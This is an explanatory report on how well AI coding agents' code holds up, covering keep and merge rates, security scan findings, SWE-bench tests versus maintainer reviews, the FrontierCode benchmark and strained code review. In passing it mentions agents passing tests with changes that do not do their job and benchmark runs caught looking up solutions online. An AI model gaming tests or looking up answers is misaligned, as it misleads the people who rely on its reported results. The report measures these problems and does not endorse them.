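Inattention is a less likely explanation for the rise since April. The rise was larger in collaborative sessions, where people still wrote some of the committed code themselves and so were presumably looking at the files. If less scrutiny were the main cause, the rise would probably have been larger among vibe coders.

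### Security problems in the kept code

If vibe coders check less, more faults should remain in the code they keep. For the April release, Baumann and colleagues scanned the project before and after each commit with Semgrep, a program that looks for known insecure patterns. They counted a pattern as introduced if it appeared only after the commit, and as fixed if it disappeared.

| Findings per 1,000 added lines | Introduced | Fixed | Net increase |
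|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Collaborative | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Vibe coding | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

At these rates, 10,000 lines of vibe-coded changes would introduce between seven and eight findings and fix about five, while the same amount of human-only code would introduce about one. Vibe coding introduced findings at roughly nine times the human-only rate, and the net increase after fixes was six times as large.

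The high rate of fixes suggests that vibe coders worked more on security-sensitive code, which would raise the figures in both columns. For every finding fixed, vibe coding introduced 1.5 new ones, collaborative coding 1.75 and human-only coding 2. So the table doesn't show that a vibe coder would introduce more problems than someone else doing the same job.

The vibe coding rates are also based on little code. Vibe coding made up 41% of sessions, but the overall rate of 0.11 findings per 1,000 lines is possible only if vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the added lines. Most of the findings came from one rule about how JavaScript code builds file paths. Semgrep also flags patterns that may be harmless in context, such as a path that no outsider can influence.

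In April, 100 committed lines cost a median of $0.13 and took 12.6 minutes with vibe coding, compared with $0.05 and 4.8 minutes with collaborative coding. Small commits may also help explain why vibe coding looked expensive, because an agent has to read much of the same project whether it changes 20 lines or 200.

### Random assignment and the Keep Rate

Arena uses random assignment to compare models. When developers keep more code, the same method can also separate the effect of better code from the effect of less careful review. If developers are randomly assigned to one of two agents, both groups should start out equally careful, so any early difference in how much code they keep reflects the agents.

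Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor runs experiments of this kind and tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the project after fixed periods. Code that a developer commits and then has the agent redo the next day can lower the Keep Rate, while SWE-chat's measures would count it as kept. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from the user's reply whether they are satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting an error message counts as a bad one.

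Heule and Katz describe one trial in which using a more expensive model to summarise the conversation made a negligible difference to quality. They give no Keep Rates, though Keep Rates for successive models would be some of the best available evidence on how the gap is changing.

### Accepted, merged and reverted

Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, which covered tens of thousands of users of the Cursor code editor. More experienced developers accepted the agent's edits more often, by about 6% of the average rate for each standard deviation in years worked. With autocomplete, junior developers accepted more.

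This could mean that experienced developers give better instructions and get code closer to what they wanted, or that they accept code more quickly because they trust their ability to judge it. Schulz notes that acceptance depends on both how well the output matches the user's intent and the user's threshold for applying it, so the rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Sarkar also compared companies that already used Cursor with companies that didn't, before and after the agent became the default. Merged pull requests rose by 39% at the companies using Cursor, relative to the others. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that someone later undid, did not change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

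A steady revert rate means the extra pull requests weren't noticeably worse by this measure, but there are still more reverts to deal with. A company that used to merge 100 pull requests a month and revert two would now merge 139 and revert about 2.8. The revert rate also reflects only problems serious enough for someone to undo the whole change. A developer who finds an unwanted infinite scroll is more likely to ask the agent to replace it than to revert the whole change.

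Cursor (2026) has also published merge rates for agents that run on its own servers. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations led to a pull request, and 67% of those were merged. More than 80% of conversations with 12 or more turns led to a pull request, and 59% of those were merged. So about 22% of one-turn conversations ended in a merge, compared with at least 47% of those with 12 or more turns.

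That doesn't mean more turns improve an agent's work, because people have reason to abandon a hopeless attempt early and continue one that is going well. The lower merge rate after long conversations may reflect harder tasks or requests the agent kept misunderstanding.

Microsoft's .NET team used GitHub Copilot's coding agent for ten months on one of its main projects. According to daily.dev, a news site for developers, the agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535. Microsoft calculates a success rate of 67.9%, excluding the 90 still open. The rate was 84.7% for removing or cleaning up code and 54.5% for making it faster.

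The success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave the agent proper instructions for setting up the project. If the instructions caused the increase, the team closed a large part of the gap without changing the model. But Microsoft warns that it also changed which tasks it gave the agent over the ten months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable work.

### How long merged code lasts

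Merged code can still need replacing soon afterwards. GitClear, a company that analyses code histories, examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that the share undone or updated within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread. If the same is true of agents, some of the code counted as kept still needs fixing.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested this on 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. They followed each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. They compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project, which matters because developers also rewrite each other's code. SWE-chat has no human baseline, so we can't tell from it whether 59.4% is low or about what developers keep of their own first drafts.

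Code written by AI agents lasted at least as long as code written by humans. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines. At any given moment, a line that had not yet been changed was about 17% less likely to be changed if an agent had written it than if a human had.

Developers changed human and agent code at similar rates in the first two weeks, the period GitClear studied, with no reliable difference between them. They changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of lines from Devin (an agent sold as an autonomous engineer), and 8.3% of lines from the other agents, mainly Copilot and Codex. The advantage of agents' code appeared only after those two weeks.

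The size of that advantage depends on whether one gives equal weight to each pull request or to each line. Rahman and colleagues weight pull requests equally. When they weighted lines equally instead, the difference between agents and humans was no longer statistically significant. They explain their choice with an invented project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

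*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up, describes another source of error. Projects often contain copies of other people's software, which are updated in bulk. When every line had equal weight, including these copies raised the share of changed human lines from 30.1% to 50.3%. This would have made agents look much better for reasons unrelated to the agents' code.

Devin's code may have improved over time. Across the whole study, its lines lasted about as long as human lines, but among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, they were 39% less likely than human lines to be changed at any given moment. That figure is based on only 133 of Devin's pull requests. For the other agents, the advantage over human code nearly disappeared when the researchers compared only code merged in the same project and month, but few months had enough of both kinds to give a precise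 estimate.

Code may also last because nobody has found its faults yet, but this does not seem to be common. If it were, bug fixes should make up a much larger share of later changes to agents' code than to human code. The shares were 35.6% and 32.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

These results describe agents' code after people have corrected it. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 of the agents' merged pull requests and found that both the agent and a human had made substantial changes in 22% of them. If a developer replaced the infinite scroll with numbered pages before the merge, they would have closed the gap by hand, and the finished list could then go unchanged for years.

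## Whether code that passes its tests is the code maintainers wanted

Rahman and colleagues followed only code that a maintainer had already accepted. Most published scores for coding agents are based on automated tests, which are an easier standard to meet, and an agent can pass them with a change that the project's maintainers would not accept.

### How a benchmark scores a change

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time one of the most cited of these benchmarks, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each began as a report of something wrong or missing, which a person fixed in a pull request that the maintainers merged. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, the agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. That change must pass two sets of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed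 after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything.

Suppose the report is a request for numbered pages on the orders list. One test checks that page 2 shows orders 21 to 40, and another checks that searching the list still works. An agent could pass both while building its own page buttons instead of reusing the ones on the customers list. It could also reformat three unrelated files, or break the monthly export if no test covers it. A maintainer would object to any of these, but the benchmark would count the result as a success.

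Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different but equally good solution. For example, a test might look for a function name that the report never mentioned. Epoch AI estimated that only 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI went further in February 2026, arguing that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier, partly because of its tests and partly because of contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training.

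### Four maintainers, 296 changes

METR compared the tests with the judgement of maintainers in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes addressed 95 problems and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

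The maintainers reviewed each change in GitHub, as they normally would, and said whether they would merge it and, if not, why. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. It also asked them to overlook missing tests. This helped the agents, because a real project would often require tests.

Reviewers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. To measure this, METR also had maintainers review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68%. On average, they judged the human-written changes to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were probably close.

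METR uses that 68% as the baseline for the AI scores:

adjusted score = share the maintainers approved ÷ 0.68

If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning that they approve its changes half as often as human-written ones. The test scores need no adjustment because every human-written change passed the tests.

METR's counts imply that about 57% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 22%, a difference of 35 points. Adjusting the merge rate by dividing it by 0.68 raises it to about 32%, and METR puts the average difference between the two adjusted scores at 24 points.

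The calculation assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. METR checked this on the other 31 changes, which covered 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid solution had failed the tests. Those 31 changes weren't a random sample, but the assumption looks reasonable for these projects.

The baseline is less certain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true approval rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the difference between about 17 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised code from their own projects and judged it more leniently, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the whole difference.

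### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and others didn't properly fix the problem even though they had passed the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors of this last kind. The tests therefore missed bugs as well as style problems.

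The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing changes didn't do their main job. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on the approval rate, but on many problems where the earlier model had failed the tests, maintainers now objected only to code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5, the only OpenAI model in the study, was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

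The step to Opus 4 shows the gap changing from code that didn't work to working code in the wrong style. A yes-or-no decision can hide this kind of progress. A maintainer would much rather receive a correct change that duplicates the page buttons than one that shows the wrong orders on page 2, but both count as rejections. The step to Sonnet 4.5 suggests that style can improve too.

The agents had one attempt at each problem and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human contributor told to "use the page buttons we already have" would usually fix the change and resubmit it, and an agent might do so in a single turn. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept, and it expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. Because the 24-point gap is based on first drafts, it indicates how often someone would have to ask for more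 work but gives little information about how much.

### A disputed trend

If test scores rise faster than maintainers' approval, they will exaggerate how quickly the gap is closing. METR found some sign of this. The adjusted approval rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference could easily be due to chance. Among the four models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show that approval rose more slowly. The difference also varied by project. Test scores rose faster than approval by more than 20 points a year at Sphinx and pytest, while approval rose faster at scikit-learn.

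METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
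| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks about six times as long when judged by the tests as when judged by the maintainers' standard. METR trusts this difference in level but not the trend, because the benchmark's problems vary too little in length to estimate precisely how long a task a model can handle.

A widely discussed blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further, concluding from the same data that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. It hid one model at a time, fitted a pattern to the other four, and checked how well the pattern predicted the hidden model's approval rate. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, followed by a single step up around the end of 2024 (0.0117) and a rising line (0.0129).

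The data can't support that. Those errors correspond to typical misses of about 11 percentage points for the rising line and the step, and 10 for the flat line, a trivial difference with only five models. The flat line also beat the step, so taking the test at face value would mean rejecting even the late 2024 improvement that the post describes as possible. With so few points, leaving out the first or last one changes a fitted line a lot, so a flat line can have the smallest error even if the models are improving.

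Readers of a forum copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* raised two other objections. The first was that the five models are a mixture of flagship and mid-range products from two companies, so their release order isn't a clean measure of progress. This seems right, since within the Sonnet line alone, the maintainers' time horizon rose from 2 minutes to 6 and then 8. The second was that the study stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers thought were clearly better. *Are LLMs not getting better?* had already argued that people said the same about new models all through 2025. That is a fair answer to an impression, but the question remains open until someone measures the newer models.

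### Grading for the maintainer

In June 2026, Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to do this without a maintainer reading every change. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after and specified what they would require of a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task took over 40 hours. The task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the older benchmark, because the agent is supposed to work out the rest from the project.

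The benchmark still uses tests to check whether the code works. It also checks whether the change stays within its proper scope, and it checks the quality of the agent's own tests by running them on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail. A language model judges matters such as readability. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change is scored on the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

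One task was to add a function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if the project later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker, so the change scored zero.

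Opus 4.8 either misread the request here or wrote poor code, and it is arguable which. The task said to use the function for every warning, and a literal reader could say that the model did. But a maintainer would expect a contributor to see the point of having one function, and a test of the program's output can't check for that kind of intent.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October. The reference solutions now change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1, and tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

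In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 49.1%. That score and Gemini 4 Carbon's come from Anthropic's launch comparison, which Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The other scores are Cognition's.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost on the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
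| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Fable scored 49.1%, but the share of its changes that clear every blocker must be at least that high and is probably higher, because a change that clears them all can still lose points for style. The score is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

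FrontierCode's standard is also tougher than the one the projects applied. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers found mistakes in the merged change. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human code they were shown, and human contributors might do even worse against FrontierCode's criteria. The half of the marks that Fable missed therefore can't all be counted as a gap between AI and human work.

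When the benchmark became harder, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost about 10 points each, while the other six models with scores on both versions lost 19 to 27. This could be because the strongest models are better at working out from a short description what a maintainer wants. But the new tasks are also bigger, and the weaker models may just have struggled with their size.

These version 2.0 scores don't include both a model and its direct predecessor, but the earlier versions allow a rough comparison. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, higher than either. Kimi K2.6 scored 37% and 16%, and its successor scored 44.2%, also higher than either. Version 1.1 gives zero to any run caught looking up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so its rules are unlikely to have inflated the newer models'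 scores. Other revisions make the size of the improvement uncertain, but newer models do seem to be getting closer to what maintainers want. These results are better evidence against the flat line than anything in the argument over METR's five data points.

More computing time doesn't always raise scores. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at the next setting down. At a lower cost of $6.72 per task, it matched Opus 5.5's best score, which cost $12.82 per task.

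### Merge rates in real projects

Developers seem to accept AI pull requests much more often in real work than in METR's study. Microsoft's .NET team merged about two-thirds of its agent's finished pull requests, and Cursor reported similar rates. The maintainers in METR's study approved only about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that they rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

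The way people use the models accounts for part of the difference, and newer models may account for some of it too. A developer can pick a task that suits the agent and throw away a hopeless first attempt before any maintainer sees it. Agents working on a real pull request can also respond to review comments, which METR's agents could not.

The choice of tasks can distort a trend even more than it distorts a single figure. Suppose a team gives its agent only two kinds of work, tidying code and speeding it up, and the merge rate for each starts out the same as the .NET team's.

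| | Mostly tidying | Even mix | Even mix, better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying, share of pull requests | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Tidying, merge rate | 84.7% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Speeding up, merge rate | 54.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Overall merge rate | 81.7% | 69.6% | 74.6% |

If the team moves from the first column to the third, its merge rate falls by seven points, even though the agent has improved by five points on both kinds of work. A team that became more cautious and gave the agent only tidying work would see its merge rate rise even if the agent had not improved. This makes the rise in the .NET team's merge rate hard to interpret.

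Separate merge rates for each kind of task would remove much of this distortion. They would still depend on how strict the maintainers are, and METR expects that standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code.

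## Whether code reviewers can keep up

Maintainers may change their standards for AI-written code, but they also need time to apply those standards. If the volume of code rises faster than the error rate falls, reviewers will receive more faulty changes, even though each is less likely to be faulty.

Suppose a team used to receive 100 changes a month, of which 20% had a fault or didn't do what the team wanted. With a better agent it receives 250, and 12% are faulty. The reviewers may keep catching 80% of the faulty changes, or they may rush and catch only 60%.

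| Per month | Old tool | New tool, same care | New tool, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Share reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Faulty changes missed | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Missed per 100 changes | 4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

If reviewers are less careful, the number of missed faults triples, but the rate rises only from 4 to 4.8 per 100 changes. A manager who tracks the rate would see little wrong, even though users would run into three times as many problems. To keep the number of missed faults at four, reviewers would have to catch 87% of the faulty changes while reviewing two and a half times as much.

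None of this is inevitable. If the new agent's error rate were 8%, reviewers would receive the same 20 faulty changes as before.

### Three times the code, half again as many reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. At that volume, the share of pull requests with errors would have had to fall by about two-thirds to keep the number of faulty ones steady.

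The company filled most of the gap with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough count. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, 11 had no human review. It now handles about 310, and about 99 have none. Pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more detailed review, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing to comment on.

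Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, so it includes hours when a change was waiting in someone's queue. The labelled changes also received about 9% more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision.

Overall waiting times fell in early 2026, mainly because more changes skipped detailed review. Among changes that still got a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from about 63 before the volume surged.

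Code reviewers at Meta face the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year the average change by a human developer roughly doubled in length and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which implies about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

### What reviewers say they require

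Most reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they started with less trust in the AI-written ones, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes.

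| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour most often settle approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases most often settles it | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block the change if still unsure | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The questions about doubt described a part of the change that was probably right but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time.

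Respondents rely less on passing tests when deciding whether to approve AI-written changes, but they still use tests to investigate the code. For complicated logic, 65% said they run or inspect the tests on AI-written changes, compared with 52% on human-written ones. An agent's own tests can repeat its mistakes or leave out an important case, and METR's maintainers found functional errors in changes that had passed every test.

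Reviewers have also lost some of the clues they used to get from the author. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, notes that a reviewer usually knows which parts of the code a colleague understands well and which they tend to rush. A language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so the reviewer has no hint about where to look hardest. If nobody can explain why the code works as it does, the reviewer also has to work that out. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3% of respondents when the change came from AI and 14.6% when it came from a person.

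Reasoning through the critical cases is a sensible response to weak evidence, but it is slow. A reviewer can check a test result in seconds, while this reasoning takes longer with every extra change.

The survey may exaggerate the difference, because asking about human and AI code side by side encourages people to contrast them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds in real projects, keeping changes simple may protect the code more than reviewers' suspicion of AI does.

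### What they do after a few dozen reviews

Records of actual reviews don't fit well with the stricter standards people describe. Yu and colleagues tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

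Approval rates for people's pull requests fell in these projects between January and June 2025, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. In January, the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about 7 percentage points lower than for people's. By June it was about 10 points higher, partly because of that fall.

Both sets of findings could be right if reviewers start out suspicious and relax with experience. But the survey found only a weak tendency for people who had reviewed more AI-written changes to trust them more. Reviewers may therefore relax in practice without changing how they describe their standards.

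Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments, and the researchers argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But the number of comments usually depends on how many problems the code has as well as how closely reviewers look. Better code would therefore raise approvals and reduce comments even if reviewers read every line, which weakens this argument. The researchers didn't measure code quality directly and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

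The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. That looks more like a growing backlog than reviewers reading more slowly.

Many agent-written changes in open-source projects have no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Only agents had reviewed another 23%, and a person had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%. Some people may read a change and merge it without commenting, so the share that nobody read may be lower than 61%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79% of merged changes that a person and an AI had written together.

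### Popular tools, the same backlog

AI tools could in principle solve the problem, because a company can buy more automated review as its volume of code grows. Developers like these tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a Microsoft study by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), combined interviews with 24 developers and 2,590 survey responses from a large software company. Of those asked, 78% said AI had made their own reviewing better and 68% said it had made it faster.

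Of the people asked, 56% said keeping up with pull requests had become harder since AI began writing code, and only 22% said it had become easier. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't.

The tools may still be useful despite this, because the people with the biggest backlogs have the most reason to use them. One developer in the interviews built a review agent after realising that reviewing alone could fill eight hours a day. Suppose one reviewer handles 10 changes a week at 30 minutes each, which takes 5 hours. A second has 20 changes and uses AI to cut each review from 30 minutes to 20, which takes 6 hours 40 minutes. The tool saves the second reviewer more than three hours a week, but a survey would still show the AI user having more trouble keeping up. To measure the tools' effect, the company would have to give them to a random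 half of its reviewers. It may be too late for that, since 82% of respondents had already used AI for review.

The tools also create work. Of the respondents, 54% said AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too long or complicated at least half the time. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) also criticizes existing AI reviewers for commenting too much on style and too little on correctness and security.

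Developers gave the highest ratings to steps that come before human review. The most popular was for authors to review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with an AI tool. This was among the two most helpful steps for 27% of developers, while 26% chose giving reviewers more context about what the author intended, and 19% chose writing down project knowledge that had existed only in people's heads. Among ways of using AI for review, the most popular was again to run it before a person looks at the change.

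These ratings are opinions about what helped. Teams that insist on self-review may also have more careful authors or smaller changes, and nobody compared the faults that got through with and without it. But self-review should help catch misread requests, because the author knows what they asked for and the reviewer may not.

Reviewers seem to be spending more of their time on questions of intent. In the same survey, 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. But respondents were more likely to say that descriptions lacking needed context had become rarer (47%) than more common (20%). Interviewees were more negative, probably because the researchers had mostly picked people with the heaviest review loads, many of whom worked on older code.

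### What an AI reviewer can and can't catch

AI reviewers can find most planted bugs, but they can also reject many sound changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested eight models on 47 changes with a deliberate defect and 69 sound ones. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects but also made the most false rejections.

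At those rates, Sol would catch about 29 of the 30 faulty changes in the opening example, but would also reject about 128 of the 220 sound ones. Fewer than one in five of its rejections would be for a real fault. Someone would have to sort through the rejections, but the extra work may be limited because every false rejection by a GPT model included a complaint that the tests were inadequate, and an agent could often respond by adding tests without involving a person.

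More computing time can also help AI reviewers. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches for Django, a widely used web framework, and accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. For Opus 5.5, medium effort worked as well as high effort and cost less.

Extra effort is less useful when the code gives no clue about what people wanted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) asked a Claude model to review short functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a profession. One prorated an annual insurance premium by always dividing by 365 days, although the convention was to use the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how easily the model could guess the convention. In all five reviews of a function that estimated interest rates between known points, the model raised an unrelated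 concern about sorting and called the calculation correct. The test covered only five such functions, but a misread request poses a similar problem. If a developer prefers numbered pages and the AI reviewer has never seen that preference, it has no reason to object to a well-built infinite scroll.

### Agents that review their own code

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom completed it. Forty-seven percent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45%, and 38% said review had become slower since they adopted AI, compared with 25% who said it had become faster.

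CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers believe that review is the bottleneck and that an agent shouldn't check its own work. The bottleneck is still plausible, because He and colleagues found one in company records without funding from a review vendor.

An agent reviewing its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that produced it. A reviewing model from a different company might catch mistakes peculiar to the first model, but it can't supply a missing requirement. When *The Specification as Quality Gate* repeated its test with four models from three families, detection rates again ranged from 0% to 100%.

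In the same LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Checking the flags removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch faults the tool missed.

Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. On another question, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The 58% may still catch a change that solves the wrong problem, but they are more likely to miss a subtle bug.

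### Do more faults get through?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, even as human review declined. That share should have risen if overloaded reviewers were letting much more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature, whether within one week or two.

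This is the best evidence against the fears in the surveys, but it is more about the rate of faults than the number. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts. This resembles the middle column of the opening table, where more faults get through in total but fewer per change. Counting reverts and quick fixes also misses code that works but is hard to maintain, and mismatches that people tolerate. He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems.

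Adams and colleagues report even better results from Meta, where an automated system called RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. It first filters out sensitive code and uses a model to predict how likely each change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, while changes from trusted automated sources qualify if they are in the safest half. A language model then reads the change, which passes only if the model rates its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes reviewed this way were reverted a third as often as others and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

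RADAR picks changes that look safe, and these changes should cause less trouble whoever reviews them, so the figures don't show that it reviews as well as a person would. They do suggest that a company can stop having people review routine changes without obvious harm, which leaves reviewers more time for the risky ones. However, the risk score predicts incidents, and a feature that works but isn't what anyone asked for may never cause an incident.

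Other data suggest the opposite. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers and found that churn, or code that developers soon rewrite or delete, rose by 861% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Churn can rise because the first version was bad, but also because agents have made rewriting easier, so the increase doesn't measure how many faults reviewers missed.

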